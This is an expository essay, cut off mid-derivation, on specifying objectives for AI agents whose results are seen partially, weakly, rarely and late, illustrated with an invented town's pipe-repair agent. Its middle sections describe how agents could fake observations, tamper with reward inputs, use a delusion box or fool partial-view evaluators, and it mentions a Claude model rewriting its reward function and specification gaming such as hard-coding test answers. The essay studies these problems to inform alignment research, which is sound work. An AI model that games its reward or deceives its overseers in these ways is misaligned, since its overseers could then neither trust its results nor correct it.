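# Specifying objectives for AI agents when results are seen poorly, rarely and late

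## Agents, observations and objectives

An AI agent is a program that acts repeatedly in an environment, such as a website or a company's accounts, and chooses each action based on what has happened so far. Its *objective* is the quantity that its builders designed or trained it to make large. The *designer*, the person or organisation that sets the objective, usually cares about an *outcome*, which is a result in the world, such as a patient's health in ten years. But a designer can write, train and check an objective only through *observations*, which are whatever a sensor, person or program registers. Much of the difficulty of specifying objectives comes from the gap between outcomes and observations. Most of the vocabulary for describing this problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error against a numerical score.

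### An invented example: 10,000 water pipes

An invented town hires an AI agent for three years to maintain 10,000 buried water pipes, about 500 of which leak. Once a year the town runs an unreliable acoustic survey, which raises an alarm at 30% of leaking pipes and 20% of pipes that don't leak. The agent decides which pipes to open and which repair to order. A good repair replaces the cracked section and costs €3,000. A bad repair puts a clamp over the crack and costs €1,000. The clamp stops the leak just as well, but it then corrodes, and after about fifteen years the pipe bursts at a cost of €20,000. Repair bills vary so much with depth and soil that a low bill doesn't prove the agent ordered a clamp. Each year inspectors dig up 50 randomly chosen pipes, and they can easily tell a clamp from a new section.

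### States, actions and policies

The *state* is the full condition of the world at one moment, whether or not anyone sees it. In the town, it includes every crack and clamp. An *action* is whatever the agent can do at a given step, and a *policy* is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed. The standard model combining these is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) write it as a tuple $(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$ in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, and add a discount factor $\gamma$ for the sum of rewards.

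| Symbol | Meaning | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | the set of possible states | every possible condition of the 10,000 pipes |
| $A$ | the set of actions | replace a section, fit a clamp, leave a pipe alone |
| $T(s,a,s')$ | the probability that state $s'$ follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ | includes the chance that a clamp gives way this year |
| $R(s,a)$ | the reward: the expected immediate score for taking $a$ in $s$ | minus the year's losses in euros |
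| $\Omega$ | the set of possible observations | alarm or silence at each pipe |
| $O(s',a,o)$ | the probability of observation $o$ once action $a$ has led to state $s'$ | 30% for an alarm at a leaking pipe |
| $\gamma$ | the discount factor, between 0 and 1 | how much a euro lost next year counts today |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Without $\Omega$ and $O$, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the agent always knows the state.

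*Partial observability* means that observations do not determine the state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a robot whose camera shows a door. The same image fits many places in the building, and each place may call for a different action. A policy that chooses each action from the latest image alone will do the same thing at every such door. Memory helps because the agent can keep a *belief state*, a probability for each state given everything it has done and observed, and update it by Bayes' rule.

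An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows how an agent can update its beliefs about where it is. Four squares lie in a row. The third is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent starts with probability 1/3 on each of squares 1, 2 and 4. When it tries to move east, it goes east with probability 0.9 and west with probability 0.1, but stays in place if the end of the row blocks it. After one such move it does not see the goal, which rules out square 3. It can be on square 1 only if the move failed from square 1 or 2, which has probability 2 × 1/3 × 0.1, or 0.067. Squares 2 and 4 each get 1/3 × 0.9, or 0.30. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for squares 1, 2 and 4. After another move east without seeing the goal, these become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so the agent has a fair idea of where it is even though the squares it has seen all look the same.

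This works because the agent knows $T$ and $O$ exactly. Real agents seldom do, and even when they do, the exact calculation is infeasible for all but small problems, as Murphy notes. The table also implicitly assumes that the reward $R(s,a)$ takes the true state as its input, which matters more for setting objectives. Only the agent has a partial view in this model. A mathematician writing down a POMDP can define the reward this way, but the town can't, because nobody there knows the state of the pipes either.

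Language-model agents fit the same description. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simulated shopping site as its example. The observation is the current web page and the task instruction, and the action is a text command that searches or clicks "buy now". Everything behind the page is part of the state. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) contrast this with the older way of tuning chatbots on human preferences, which they treat as a single-step decision problem where the episode ends after one response to one prompt. An evaluator of that single step can see the whole response, but when an agent works through hundreds of steps in a changing environment, most of its effects are not on the evaluator's screen.

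### Reward, return and what a score can express

A *reward function* scores each step. The *return* is the sum of those scores over a whole run, usually discounted:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t),$$

where $T$ now stands for the last step of the run. Training pushes the policy towards a high expected return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps counts for $0.99^{15} = 0.86$, in Murphy's example, and after 17 steps for 0.84. With $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. One can also read $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the run ends at each step.

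The *horizon* is how far ahead an objective counts consequences. Discounting is one way to shorten it, and stopping the sum at a fixed date is another. Suppose the town discounts at 3% a year, so $\gamma = 0.97$. A €20,000 burst in fifteen years still counts as $0.97^{15} \times 20{,}000$, or about €12,700, but it isn't counted at all if the sum stops when the contract ends in year three.

Can a single number per step carry everything a designer wants? Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of such a number. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. The designer's preferences between histories, and between gambles over histories, must satisfy the four classical axioms of expected utility:

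- completeness: any two options can be ranked, if only as equals;
- transitivity: there are no cycles;
- independence: mixing the same third option into both sides of a choice does not reverse it;
- continuity: between a better and a worse option there is always some gamble exactly as good as a middling one.

Their own fifth axiom requires that putting the same step in front of two histories scales the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step. Preferences can be represented by a reward function and a discount if and only if they meet all five axioms.

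Even an ordinary-sounding goal, such as maximising one reward while keeping the expected value of another above a floor, can violate independence and continuity. A town that wanted the fewest bursts subject to a cap on average spending might therefore have no reward function that represents its goal. Pricing everything in euros avoids that problem, but it doesn't make results visible any sooner. Bowling and colleagues treat goals over the agent's observations and, separately, goals over the designer's observations, and in neither version do the preferences range over states that nobody observes. A burst in year eighteen enters the town's history only in that year. The theorem settles whether a score can represent a goal, but not whether anyone can compute the score while the agent is still at work.

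### Learning the reward from human comparisons

When nobody can write the reward function down, an *evaluator*, someone who judges the agent's behaviour to supply feedback, can help a program learn one. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the answers, and the agent trained to score highly on the network's predictions. For language models the recipe has three steps, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets them out: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward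 model. Fitting requires an assumption about how choices depend on value. The usual one, in the notation of Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, makes the chance of preferring run $A$ to run $B$ a logistic function of the difference in return:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(G(A) - G(B))}}.$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how reliably the evaluator picks the better run. If $\beta$ times the difference in return is 0, the evaluator picks each run half the time. At 1 the evaluator picks the better run 73% of the time, and at 3, 95% of the time. Chess ratings work the same way, with a gap in Elo points in place of the difference in return. Because the function is invertible, choice frequencies from enough comparisons determine every difference in return if the evaluator sees the full state of both runs. Recovering these differences is harder when the evaluator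 has only a partial view.

RLHF is now one of several stages in training language models, which also include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Lambert calls the learned reward in RLHF "at best a proxy objective", where a *proxy* is any measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome. The word fits the 2017 reward model of Christiano and colleagues because that model took observations and actions as inputs, but not the state.

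### Four ways for feedback to fall short

An outcome can be "hard to observe" in four different ways, and each can occur without the others.

Observation is *partial* when different states produce the same observation. Suppose an evaluator receives a photograph of a room straight after every run of a cleaning robot and studies it carefully. The photograph reliably shows whether the floor is clear, but it looks the same whether the robot put the toys in the cupboard or in the bin.

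Feedback is *weak* when it barely depends on the true difference in value. The strength of that dependence is its *fidelity*, and fidelity can be low with everything in plain view. Give a reader ten minutes with two complete forty-page contracts, one of which has a ruinous clause on page 31. Nothing is missing and the verdict comes the same day, yet it is close to a coin flip. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models such judgements by letting the multiplier in the choice rule vary from one comparison to the next:

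$$\text{log-odds of choosing } A = \eta + \beta\,\Delta,$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that full deliberation would find, $\beta$ is the attention this particular comparison gets, and $\eta$ is a default lean, towards the option shown first, for instance. Set $\eta$ to zero. A true difference of 4 with a multiplier of 0.05 gives log-odds of 0.2, which is a 55% chance of choosing the better option. A true difference of 0.2 with a multiplier of 1 gives 55% as well. Xing calls the former comparison hard because hidden and the latter hard because close, and a standard reward model, which assumes one multiplier throughout, records both as near-ties. If the multiplier is zero, the labels carry no information about the difference at all.

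Partial and weak observation overlap here. If two runs differ only inside the cupboard, the photograph looks the same for both, so the multiplier must be zero. The distinction is still worth keeping because a slower and better-paid reader will find the clause on page 31, whereas studying the photograph more closely will not show what is inside the cupboard.

Feedback is *rare* when evaluators check few of the cases. This can be fairly harmless on its own. Christiano and colleagues' agent learned most of the tasks they tried from feedback on less than 1% of its interactions, which took between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time per task. The clips people judged showed what mattered, each could be judged in three to five seconds, and nothing important happened years afterwards.

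An outcome is *late* when it follows the decision by months or years. An agent that chooses which apple varieties to plant faces a late outcome. Anyone can inspect each tree in the orchard, and the grower will weigh the crop from every row on an accurate scale, but there is no crop to weigh until the trees bear fruit.

The town has all four problems. The survey is partial, because a clamped pipe and a properly mended one set off alarms at the same rate. It is also weak. With 500 leaks, the sensors raise about 150 alarms at leaking pipes and 1,900 at pipes that aren't leaking, so an alarm increases the chance of a leak from 5% to only about 7%. Digs are rare, since inspectors dig up only 50 pipes a year, or 0.5% of the total. The bursts come late, about twelve years after the contract ends. A dig avoids all these problems except rarity, because it exposes the whole pipe, leaves no doubt about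 the repair, and reveals the clamp long before the burst.

### What the town wants and what it can compute

Let $c_t$ be the town's spending on repairs in year $t$, $\ell_t$ the number of pipes that leak, and $b_t$ the number that burst. Let $w$ be the yearly cost of a leak and $K$ the €20,000 cost of a burst. Over thirty years, and taking the conduct of later contractors as given, the town wants a policy $\pi$ that makes this large:

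$$J_{\text{want}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{29} \gamma^{t}\left(c_t + w\,\ell_t + K\,b_t\right)\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ denotes the average over everything that might happen under that policy. The town cannot score the agent this way, because $\ell_t$ is underground and most of the $b_t$ lie in the future. What it has by the end of the contract is the bills, the number of alarms $a_t$, any bursts so far, and the number $d_t$ of bad repairs that inspectors found, for each of which it can charge a penalty $f$:

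$$J_{\text{seen}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{2} \gamma^{t}\left(c_t + w\,a_t + K\,b_t + f\,d_t\right)\right].$$

Alarms have replaced leaks in the objective, and they are a weak proxy because their expected number is $2{,}000 + 0.1\,\ell_t$, so fixing one leak removes only a tenth of an alarm on average. The town could compensate by multiplying the price of an alarm by ten, but that would also multiply the noise by ten. The sum also stops after three years instead of thirty, unless the town finds a *surrogate*, an early measurement that predicts the late bursts.

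If a single leaking pipe is repaired in the first year, the sound repair and the clamp both stop the leak and have the same effect on the alarms. Under the objective the town wants, the sound repair costs €3,000 and the clamp costs €1,000 plus a discounted burst cost of about €12,700, so the sound repair is better by about €10,700. Under the objective the town can compute, the clamp is better by €2,000 before the penalty. Only the penalty term $f\,d_t$ counts against the clamp, and the inspectors have about a 1.5% chance of finding the clamp before the contract ends.

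## Rewarding what is seen versus achieving a result in the world

### The apricot on the plate

The town's score counts alarms, while the town cares about pipes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, described the general form of this mismatch in Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment. A designer wants an agent to put one apricot on a plate. The agent receives video from a camera in the room, and a human observer presses a reward button on seeing an apricot on the plate. A *sensory goal* concerns what arrives at the agent's inputs, such as "the reward signal reads 1". An *environmental goal* concerns the state of the world, such as "there is an apricot on the plate". As long as the observer presses the button only for real apricots, both goals call for the same behaviour. They come apart if the agent can do any of the following:

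- make a cheap fake apricot that fools the observer;
- take control of the button;
- change how a press of the button turns into the signal it receives;
- take over the signal channel itself.

Making a fake apricot requires no access to the reward machinery, so locking the button away doesn't solve the whole problem.

Arbital also has a version with variables. Let $E_1$ be 1 when there is an apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise, let $E_2, \dots, E_n$ describe the rest of the environment, and let $R$ be the reward signal. Early in training the designer restricts the agent's actions so that the last few variables stay at zero, which makes $R = E_1$. When the designer later lifts the restriction, the agent can reach settings of those variables that give $R = 1$ even though $E_1 = 0$, and these are easier to bring about than an apricot. Yudkowsky expected standard training to produce apricots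 in the early phase and fakes in the later one. The designer can't rule this out from the early data, because $R$ and $E_1$ were equal at every step.

The designer could add another signal, $Q$, that gives a warning whenever $R$ is false. But an agent that keeps getting more capable will eventually be able to interfere with $Q$ too. One suggestion is to use $Q$ only temporarily. The designer would widen the agent's range of actions several times with $Q$ switched on, then switch it off and see whether the agent has learned to leave the reward signal alone in general. Yudkowsky had more hope for a method that would identify $E_1$ as the hidden cause of the agent's inputs. An agent that has only learned not to tamper might stop making apricots if somebody else tampered with the button.

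### When the score depends only on the current image

A reward can go wrong even if nobody fakes or tampers with anything. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who writes as TurnTrout, argued this from three premises:

1. The environment is partially observable, so many states produce the same observation.
2. The reward depends only on the current observation. The designer may even have a perfect rating for each image, namely the one a wise and moral person would give it after long thought.
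3. The agent is farsighted and able to find the policy with the highest return.

Because the rating depends only on the image, it can't separate good states from bad ones that look alike. A farsighted agent will then produce a sequence of the best-rated images by whatever means the environment allows. TurnTrout concluded that there might be no reward function of this kind for which most of the best-scoring policies behave well. A designer also can't tell whether a reward function is right by studying it alone. A reward for blue pixels might lead an agent to look at blue objects or, if it can get hold of a screen, to show itself solid blue forever.

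In the cleaning robot example, the best policy depends on the environment as well as the reward function. Suppose the robot's camera now takes a photograph every minute for an hour, and each photograph of a clear floor earns 1. Putting the toys in the cupboard takes 20 minutes and earns 40. Throwing them in the bin takes 5 minutes and earns 55. If someone removes the bin, using the cupboard becomes the best policy, even though the reward function hasn't changed. In both cases, every rewarded photograph does show a clear floor.

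TurnTrout named several limits to the argument. Scoring recent observations together doesn't help much unless there are very many of them, but richer observations probably do help. The problem disappears in a fully observable environment, at least if the environment is deterministic and has finitely many states, because some reward on the current state then makes a desirable policy the only optimal one. The argument also doesn't cover training in which people grade whole stretches of behaviour, as Christiano and colleagues' evaluators did with video clips. How much this helps depends on what the stretch includes. A video of the robot's whole run would show it walking to the bin, but two seconds of clear floor would not.

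### The retraction, and what is left of the argument

The essay now carries a note that its author no longer endorses it, because it treats reward functions as specifying goals. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), TurnTrout argued that this misdescribes what a reward does. In policy-gradient training, which the 2022 essay addresses, a reward changes the network so that the actions leading up to it become more likely in similar situations. If a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, training strengthens whatever computations made the robot pick up trash, but the robot won't necessarily care about the button. The 2022 essay uses "reward optimizer" only for an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward, and argues that training does not produce such agents by default.

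TurnTrout later wrote that the 2022 essay had underestimated the chance of direct reward-seeking. It had overlooked that language models learn the concept of reward before reinforcement learning starts, so training could reinforce reasoning about it. TurnTrout still predicts that ordinary training won't produce reward-seeking spontaneously, citing Anthropic's experiment *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which a Claude model rewrote its own reward function in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is weak evidence about later systems because it comes from one older model in one artificial set-up. TurnTrout also distinguishes reward-seeking from the already common problem of *specification gaming*, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as hard-coding the answers to a program's tests.

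People also disagree about how many kinds of agent the 2022 argument covers. TurnTrout accepts that AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal but uncomputable agent, would seek reward above everything else, but doubts that real trained systems resemble it. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the essayist Gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

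In the original argument, the step from "this policy earns the most reward" to "the trained agent will look for this policy" no longer holds. The point about information still holds, because any function of the image gives the same number to every state that produces that image. The environment also still matters, even for an agent that doesn't care about reward. If the cleaning robot happens to use the bin during training, it scores 55, and training makes it more likely to use the bin again. That can't happen in a room without a bin. The original argument still holds in full for an agent that does search for the plan with the highest predicted reward.

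### A real sandwich and a printed one

If scoring the image is the problem, an obvious remedy is to have the agent infer the state behind the image and score that. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), worked through one way to do this. The designer wants food in a room. The agent has a camera, a scale and a reward signal from a person with a button, and it has learned a world model that represents the state of the world as a very long list of numbers. To give the agent a target, a person puts a sandwich in the room while the agent watches. Call the state that the agent infers at that moment $G$. The agent should then bring about states that resemble $G$ in the right respects. A function $\varphi$ boils each state $s$ down to a few features, and the utility of a state is minus the squared distance between its features and those of $G$:

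$$U(s) = -\,\lVert \varphi(s) - \varphi(G) \rVert^2.$$

Whether a real sandwich and a fake one get different utilities depends on which features $\varphi$ keeps. In state A, the agent has put a real sandwich in the room. In state B, it has put a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera and a rock of the right weight on the scale, and it has tricked the person into pressing the button. All three inputs are the same in both states, so if the features were chosen to summarise the current inputs, both states would have the same utility.

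Taylor and colleagues suggested choosing features that make *future* observations easy to predict, for any actions the agent might take. If the agent moved the camera in state B, it would see the edge of the paper, while in state A it would see the sandwich from another side. A feature that predicts this has to differ between the two states, so $\varphi(B)$ is plausibly far from $\varphi(G)$ and the fake gets a low score. The agent only needs a model that predicts what it would see if it moved the camera, so it doesn't have to move it.

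### The delusion box

The prediction trick works because the photograph fools the camera from only one angle. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) had already described a deception without this weakness, the *delusion box*, which is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own inputs. At each step the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program $d$, which turns the input from the world, $o^e$, into the input the agent receives, $o = d(o^e)$.

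They asked which idealised agents, modelled on AIXI, would use such a box. Take an agent that maximises a reward between 0 and 1. Let $p$ be its probability that the box exists and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects from honest work. Programming the box to output a constant reward of 1 is worth more than $p$. Leaving the box alone is worth less than $p\,\bar r + (1-p)$, even if the agent would get full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

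$$p > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}.$$

The threshold is 67% if honest work earns 0.5 on average, and 91% if it earns 0.9. An agent that is good at its job therefore keeps working honestly for longer, but exploration can raise $p$ past any threshold below 1.

Ring and Orseau also considered an agent with a goal defined on its observations, where the goal's value halves with every step of delay. If reaching the goal in the world takes ten steps and faking the right observations takes three, the box is worth using once $p$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, or 0.8%. An agent whose goal is to predict its inputs correctly uses the box to feed itself a predictable signal. Only a knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because the box hides the complicated world that it could be learning about. That is little help to a designer who wants an agent to do a particular task, such as serving lunch. These arguments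 are semi-formal rather than complete proofs. They concern agents that maximise their stated utility by construction, so they don't depend on the disputed question of what ordinary training produces.

In state C of the sandwich example, the agent has unplugged the camera and the scale and plugged in a delusion box. The box produces exactly the observations that would follow from a real sandwich, whatever the agent does next. Features that predict future observations are therefore the same for C as for A, so C gets the maximum score. Taylor and colleagues saw no reason for an agent to build a whole virtual world when making a sandwich is easier, but they thought this would be more likely if the real task were very hard.

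The proposed repair is to require features to change slowly from one step to the next. Just before the agent enters the box, it can still see that there is no sandwich, so the features at that moment must be far from those of A. If C had the same features as A, they would have to jump a long way in the single step into the box, which the requirement rules out. Suppose there is one feature, with value 0 for A and $G$ and 10 just before the agent enters the box, and it may change by at most 1 per step. On entry its value is at least 9, so $U(C)$ is at most $-81$, while $U(A)$ is 0.

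Requiring the feature to change slowly seems insufficient on its own. The feature could drift from 10 to 0 over ten steps inside the box without breaking the limit, and training for predictive accuracy would push it that way, since every future observation matches A. The limit would also delay credit for a real sandwich that arrives quickly. Taylor and colleagues suggested the idea as worth exploring but did not formalise it.

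### Tampering with a reward function's inputs

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives a more general account of fakes and delusion boxes. It distinguishes tampering with the reward function, for instance by rewriting its code, from tampering with the function's inputs. If a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver so that it appears to have arrived, it has tampered with an input, and the code that rewards arrival still works as written. In the paper's model, the observation is $O_t = O(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $\Theta_t$ describes how the observation currently relates to the task-relevant features of the state. $\Theta_t$ normally varies somewhat, for example when a robot turns its head. Input tampering means pushing $\Theta_t$ outside the range the designer intended.

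One example is a small grid in which an agent should push diamonds, not rocks, into a goal area. The agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. One tile adds a picture of a diamond over part of the agent's view each time the agent visits, and the picture stays there as the agent moves. The agent scores highest by covering all four tiles of its view with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

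Everitt and colleagues claim that a reward based on the whole history of actions and observations can avoid this if some deterministic policy reliably performs the task. A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history, so the history shows at every step whether the agent has followed the policy so far. The reward function can then reward the agent only as long as it keeps following the policy. In one version of the grid, the agent would be rewarded for taking one step up and one step right and then stopping. If it went to the sticker tile, it would receive no further reward, however many diamonds then appeared in view.

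Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this is of little practical use, since a designer who can write down the right policy can simply install it. A useful reward function would recognise the completed task and leave the agent to work out how to complete it. The condition is also somewhat restrictive, because in a random or unfamiliar environment no policy can perform a task reliably unless the observations carry some information about how the task is going. A reward defined on histories also can't stop an agent from replacing the reward function, because the original function no longer runs after that.

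The record also has to include what the agent did. If the town had a truthful log of the repair orders, it could pay its contractor only as long as every order so far had been for a new section. But it has only the bills, and it can't tell from them whether a repair was a clamp or a cheap replacement.

Bowling and colleagues give a general recipe for rewards on histories. If a designer's preferences meet the four classical axioms, some utility $u$ scores whole histories, and the reward for a new step $t$ after a history $h$ can be

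$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

the amount by which that step changes the score. The rewards add up to the utility of the full history. Computing them may require a complete memory of everything that has happened, which neither a limited agent nor a limited observer has.

### If the designer can see the state

Bowling and colleagues give a version of their theorem for a designer's goals, in which the designer has a separate stream of observations that can contain more than the agent's. They define the reward on the designer's stream. If that stream contains the full state, the reward can depend on the state even if the agent sees only part of it. TurnTrout's argument then fails, because it assumes that good and bad states get the same score. A programmer who trains an agent in a simulator and can read every variable is in this position. The owner of the cleaning robot could get closer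 to this position by putting a camera inside the bin. The robot doesn't need access to that camera, because the lower score is enough for training to turn it away from the bin.

Giving the designer a separate view removes one reason for the agent to leave the sensors alone. Everitt and colleagues note that when an agent and its reward function share the same observations, tampering deprives the agent of information it may need. An agent with its own sensors can cover the designer's camera without losing any information. Bowling and colleagues' theorem doesn't prevent this, because it ranks histories of the designer's observations regardless of how they came about. The agent would have nothing to fake if the designer observed the state itself, but outside a simulator the designer has only a sensor's report about the state, so the apricot problem returns with the designer's observations.

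### Scoring the agent's own model of the world

An agent may know more about the hidden state than its designer, because it has a record of its own actions and perhaps a better model. Its utility could therefore depend on what that model contains. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) and *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) describe ideal agents that treat their inputs as evidence about what is valuable in the world, rather than maximising part of the input. The designer has to specify three things that are not easy to write down, which Taylor and colleagues summarise as what a state of the world consists of, which utility functions over states are plausible beforehand, and how observations bear on which of those functions is right.

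Hibbard, a computer scientist, illustrated the idea with his dogs. He couldn't see them, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and he believed they were resting because he couldn't hear them. With no current observation of them, he used his mental model to judge that they were reasonably happy. A video of happy dogs wouldn't satisfy him, because he would know it was a video.

The formal version has two steps. The agent first finds the most probable model $q$ of its environment, given its history $h$ of actions and observations. It then averages a utility over everything that might be going on in the hidden part of the model:

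$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q)\; u_q(h, z),$$

where $z$ is a possible history of the model's hidden states.

A made-up example shows why a delusion box doesn't help an agent under this rule. Suppose the utility is 1 if there is a sandwich in the room and 0 if there isn't, and the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that someone left one there. If it switches on a box that always shows a sandwich, the image will be the same whether or not there is a real one, so Bayes' rule leaves the probability at 20% and the expected utility at 0.2. If the agent fetches a sandwich instead, the probability might rise to 95%, and the expected utility to 0.95. This result depends on the history including the agent's actions, because an agent that forgot it had switched on the box would treat the image as evidence of a real sandwich.

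Hibbard showed that the approach works in two simple examples, but did not show that it works for agents in general. The designer also has to describe the target before the agent has learned a model, for instance with text or pictures that the agent must later match to something in its model. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. An inaccurate model causes trouble much sooner than a delusion box would. In a follow-up note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard gives the example of mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and trying to dry his hair with it.

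Everitt and colleagues also found that a reward function that reads the agent's beliefs has to interpret them correctly. Retraining may change how the agent's model encodes 90% confidence in a state from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.9), and a fixed reward function would then reward the opposite result. An agent that foresees this may have a reason to prevent updates to its model. They show that an agent that plans as if its current model will stay in use does not have that reason, provided that its reward function is fixed and its model affects the world only through its actions.

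Their other condition brings back state C. If training rewards a model only for predicting observations, keeping track of the task helps only if some possible future observation would reveal how the task is going. An agent that can leave its delusion box should remember whether there is a sandwich in the room, because it might go and look. Once it has entered a box with no exit, nothing in the room affects what it will observe, so a model that leaves out the room predicts just as well. The 20% in the example above would then have nothing to refer to. The town's clamps don't have this problem because digs and bursts eventually reveal them, so a good enough model can predict better by representing them.

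### What the labels pick out

Even if the agent's model represents the right part of the world, the designer still has to tell the agent which part that is. One way is to label examples. Abram Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) gives the example of teaching a system to build bridges. If a classifier learns from camera images what counts as a bridge, the system can satisfy it by playing a video of a bridge in front of the camera. Labelling examples of such tricks "not a bridge" helps only with the tricks that someone thought of. If the classifier instead takes the state of the system's world model as its input, it should reject even a new trick, because no bridge exists in the model.

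Demski objects that another hypothesis always fits the labels at least as well as "this is a bridge", namely "people recorded this situation and labelled it as a bridge when they trained this system". More negative examples can't rule out this second hypothesis, because it agrees with every label by definition.

Fitting at least as well isn't the same as winning, since a learner may prefer the simpler of two hypotheses. But mistakes in the labels tip the balance. Suppose people label 1,000 situations and get 10 wrong. If the hypothesis "this is a bridge" allows for a 1% error rate, the probability it gives to the full set of labels is

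$$0.99^{990} \times 0.01^{10} \approx 2^{-81}.$$

If the model includes the labelling, the hypothesis about what people labelled gives the labels probability 1. A Bayesian learner would therefore prefer it unless its description were more than about 81 bits longer than the competing hypothesis's. With 10,000 labels and the same error rate, this threshold rises to about 808 bits, so collecting more labels of the same quality makes the problem worse.

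*Stable Pointers to Value II* suggests that people should judge the system's hypotheses as well as its examples. They could classify made-up cases, such as bridges in imaginary worlds where nobody labels anything. The intended hypothesis would include such a bridge, but the hypothesis "what people recorded and labelled" would exclude it. This would rule out the unintended hypothesis as Demski states it, but perhaps not a similar one, "whatever people say when asked", which also fits the answers about imaginary worlds. People would also need to understand how the system represents the cases. Getting a system to report what its model contains is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

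### The pointers problem

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) describes a difficulty that would remain even if every label were correct. People value things like trees and the happiness of strangers. In a Bayesian model of a person, these are *latent variables*, which the person infers from sense data but never observes directly. The inference can be wrong, as when someone mistakes a grimace for a smile. The person acts to maximise the expected value of some utility $u(X)$, where $X$ stands for the latent variables in their world model. They want strangers to be happy, not merely to believe that strangers are happy. An AI system meant to help must therefore work out what, if anything, $X$ corresponds to in the world or in its own model. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem.

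Asking people directly what they want doesn't solve the problem of separating results from what is seen. Suppose a system shows someone pictures of different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person marks down a few worlds in which news pictures show mass graves, but misses the killings in worlds without such pictures. The system may conclude that people want mass killings kept out of the news. It could instead ask the person to rank its possible actions, but they would have to predict what those actions will do and may lack the concepts for it, as someone from a premodern society would if asked about genetic engineering. Observing people's choices also can't show how much they care about strangers whom those choices will never affect.

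The system must also choose which model of the world to use. If it adopts the person's model, it inherits that model's mistakes. If it uses a better one, the things the person cares about may not be in it. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of someone who values the happiness of ghosts. Trees are more likely to be in both models. Anyone who examines one tree learns something about the others, so even a mind with a very different model of the world would probably find the concept useful.

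"Leak" presumably refers to something real, as "tree" does and "ghost" doesn't, but its boundary is blurry. An agent that modelled the water flow in detail might find that nearly every old joint seeps a little, with no clear gap between seeping and leaking. An agent that minimises leaks in its own model has to decide how much seepage counts as a leak. The town would have to decide this too, even if it dug up all 10,000 pipes and saw how much each joint seeps.

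## Learning an objective from evaluators who see only part

A score computed from a photograph can't distinguish things put in the cupboard from things put in the bin, but a person looking at it can at least allow for both explanations. Lang and colleagues worked out what RLHF trains an agent to maximise when its evaluators see only part of each run, and how far a learner can correct for their limited view by modelling it.

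### How good a run looks

In their model the agent sees the full state and the evaluator doesn't. Let $\vec{s}$ be a run, written as its sequence of states, and let $\vec{o} = O(\vec{s})$ be the sequence of observations that reaches the evaluator. This notation assumes that observations are *deterministic*: a state always produces the same observation, though several states may share one. After seeing $\vec{o}$, the evaluator assigns a probability $B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})$ to each run that might have produced it, and values what they saw at the expected return under that belief:

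$$(BG)(\vec{o}) = \sum_{\vec{s}} B(\vec{s} \mid \vec{o})\, G(\vec{s}).$$

The evaluator's belief can be any probability distribution, whether or not it comes from careful Bayesian reasoning. When the evaluator compares two runs, the usual logistic choice rule applies, with the expected returns under that belief replacing the true returns.

A standard RLHF learner inverts the choice rule as if the labels came from someone who had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, it arrives at

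$$\tilde{G}(\vec{s}) - \tilde{G}(\vec{s}\,') = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{P(\vec{s} \succ \vec{s}\,')}{P(\vec{s}\,' \succ \vec{s})} = (BG)(O(\vec{s})) - (BG)(O(\vec{s}\,')).$$

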